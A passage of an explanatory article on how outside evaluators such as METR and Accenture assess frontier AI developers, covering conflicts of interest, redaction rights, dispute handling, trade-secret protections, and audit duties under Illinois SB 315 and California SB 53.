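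METR does not take payment from the companies for these assessments, but it accepts free credits for using their models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth during the six days at OpenAI. This is a small conflict of interest, because METR used the credits only for the analysis.

Accenture's position is weaker. Anthropic pays it, and said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may want good relations with a leading supplier. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has proposed minimum conditions for embedded assessments, wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, a condition Accenture probably cannot meet.

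An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for its next invitation. METR's work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", Wijk and colleagues write. They stand by their conclusions, but say that some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing were influenced by fear of discouraging other developers from admitting investigators. Any invited inspector faces this kind of pressure. Long stays add the risk of regulatory capture. To reduce it, Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator's staff outside the company periodically review the findings.

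No law requires Anthropic to keep METR in its offices. Amodei made the commitment unilaterally and could presumably withdraw it the same way, although that would be embarrassing after so much publicity. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge would make it harder for Anthropic to stop using outside evaluators altogether than to replace METR with another one.

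The right to redact can matter as much as the right to refuse entry. OpenAI agreed to let Wijk and colleagues describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. To protect themselves, they included a statement at the top of the report about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text. With an information barrier, the two sides agree before the measurement on what the inspector may learn, but a company with a right to redact reads the findings before deciding what to remove.

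*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can still require some redactions. Amodei has proposed limiting these to material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties. Under his proposal, a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. But Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a damaging finding could easily concern either. Evaluators would then need to be free to say that a redaction had changed what readers could conclude.

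If a company rejects a finding, an evaluator can do little except publish it. METR's account of its March visit describes no procedure for that case. Anthropic did fix one serious problem within a day, but by its own choice. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to answer for the response and the company to publish its reasons for declining any recommendation. They would send serious disputes to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and would eventually add a government as a last resort. But they accept that companies may not volunteer for an assessment that could end with a report to the authorities.

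### Trade secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, perhaps by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed devices, limits on copying, separation from unrelated work, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They note that an evaluator bound by a waiting period may be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a rival. But evaluators may visit several developers, and *Expanding External Access* warns that they could unintentionally pass on know-how.

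Some of these protections also weaken the inspection. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity, which helps catch misuse but also lets the company see what the evaluators suspect. The EU's rules let the Commission have such logging switched off. An embedded evaluator with no legal powers would have to negotiate for that.

Written findings could end up in court, as happened to Capital One. The evaluator could promise to warn the company about any demand for documents, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment. The company could promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope. Neither promise would bind a judge who wanted the documents. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

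Assessments also take up the time of a developer's engineers, security staff and lawyers. A single liaison and standard contracts would reduce the burden, and much of the work resembles setting up a new employee. The staff shortage is probably more serious for evaluators, since few organisations can do this work and anyone sent to one developer is unavailable for another.

### What Illinois and California require

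Two state laws make part of this compulsory. One of them, California's SB 53, requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They cover internal use, which outside testers seldom see, but the company writes them itself, and the reporting duty does not require it to admit an inspector.

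Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Each year they must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether they comply with that section of the law. Each company writes its own framework, so a company whose framework requires very little could still pass the audit.

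Under the Illinois law, a large developer can no longer refuse every auditor. This also removes the advantage that companies gain by refusing assessment when it is voluntary. But the company still chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit firm earns $5 million a year in profit from a client and hopes to keep that client for another four years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client from 10 to 50 percent, the report would cost the firm an expected $8 million. The firm therefore has a financial reason to be lenient, unless it expects to lose more than that if somebody discovers what a lenient report left out.

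*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that could take away an auditor's accreditation. Wells Fargo also hired and paid its own reviewers, but the San Francisco Fed had to approve them and could demand another review. The bank could not grow until the Federal Reserve was satisfied. An Illinois auditor would have much more influence if a regulator had to approve its appointment and dismissal.
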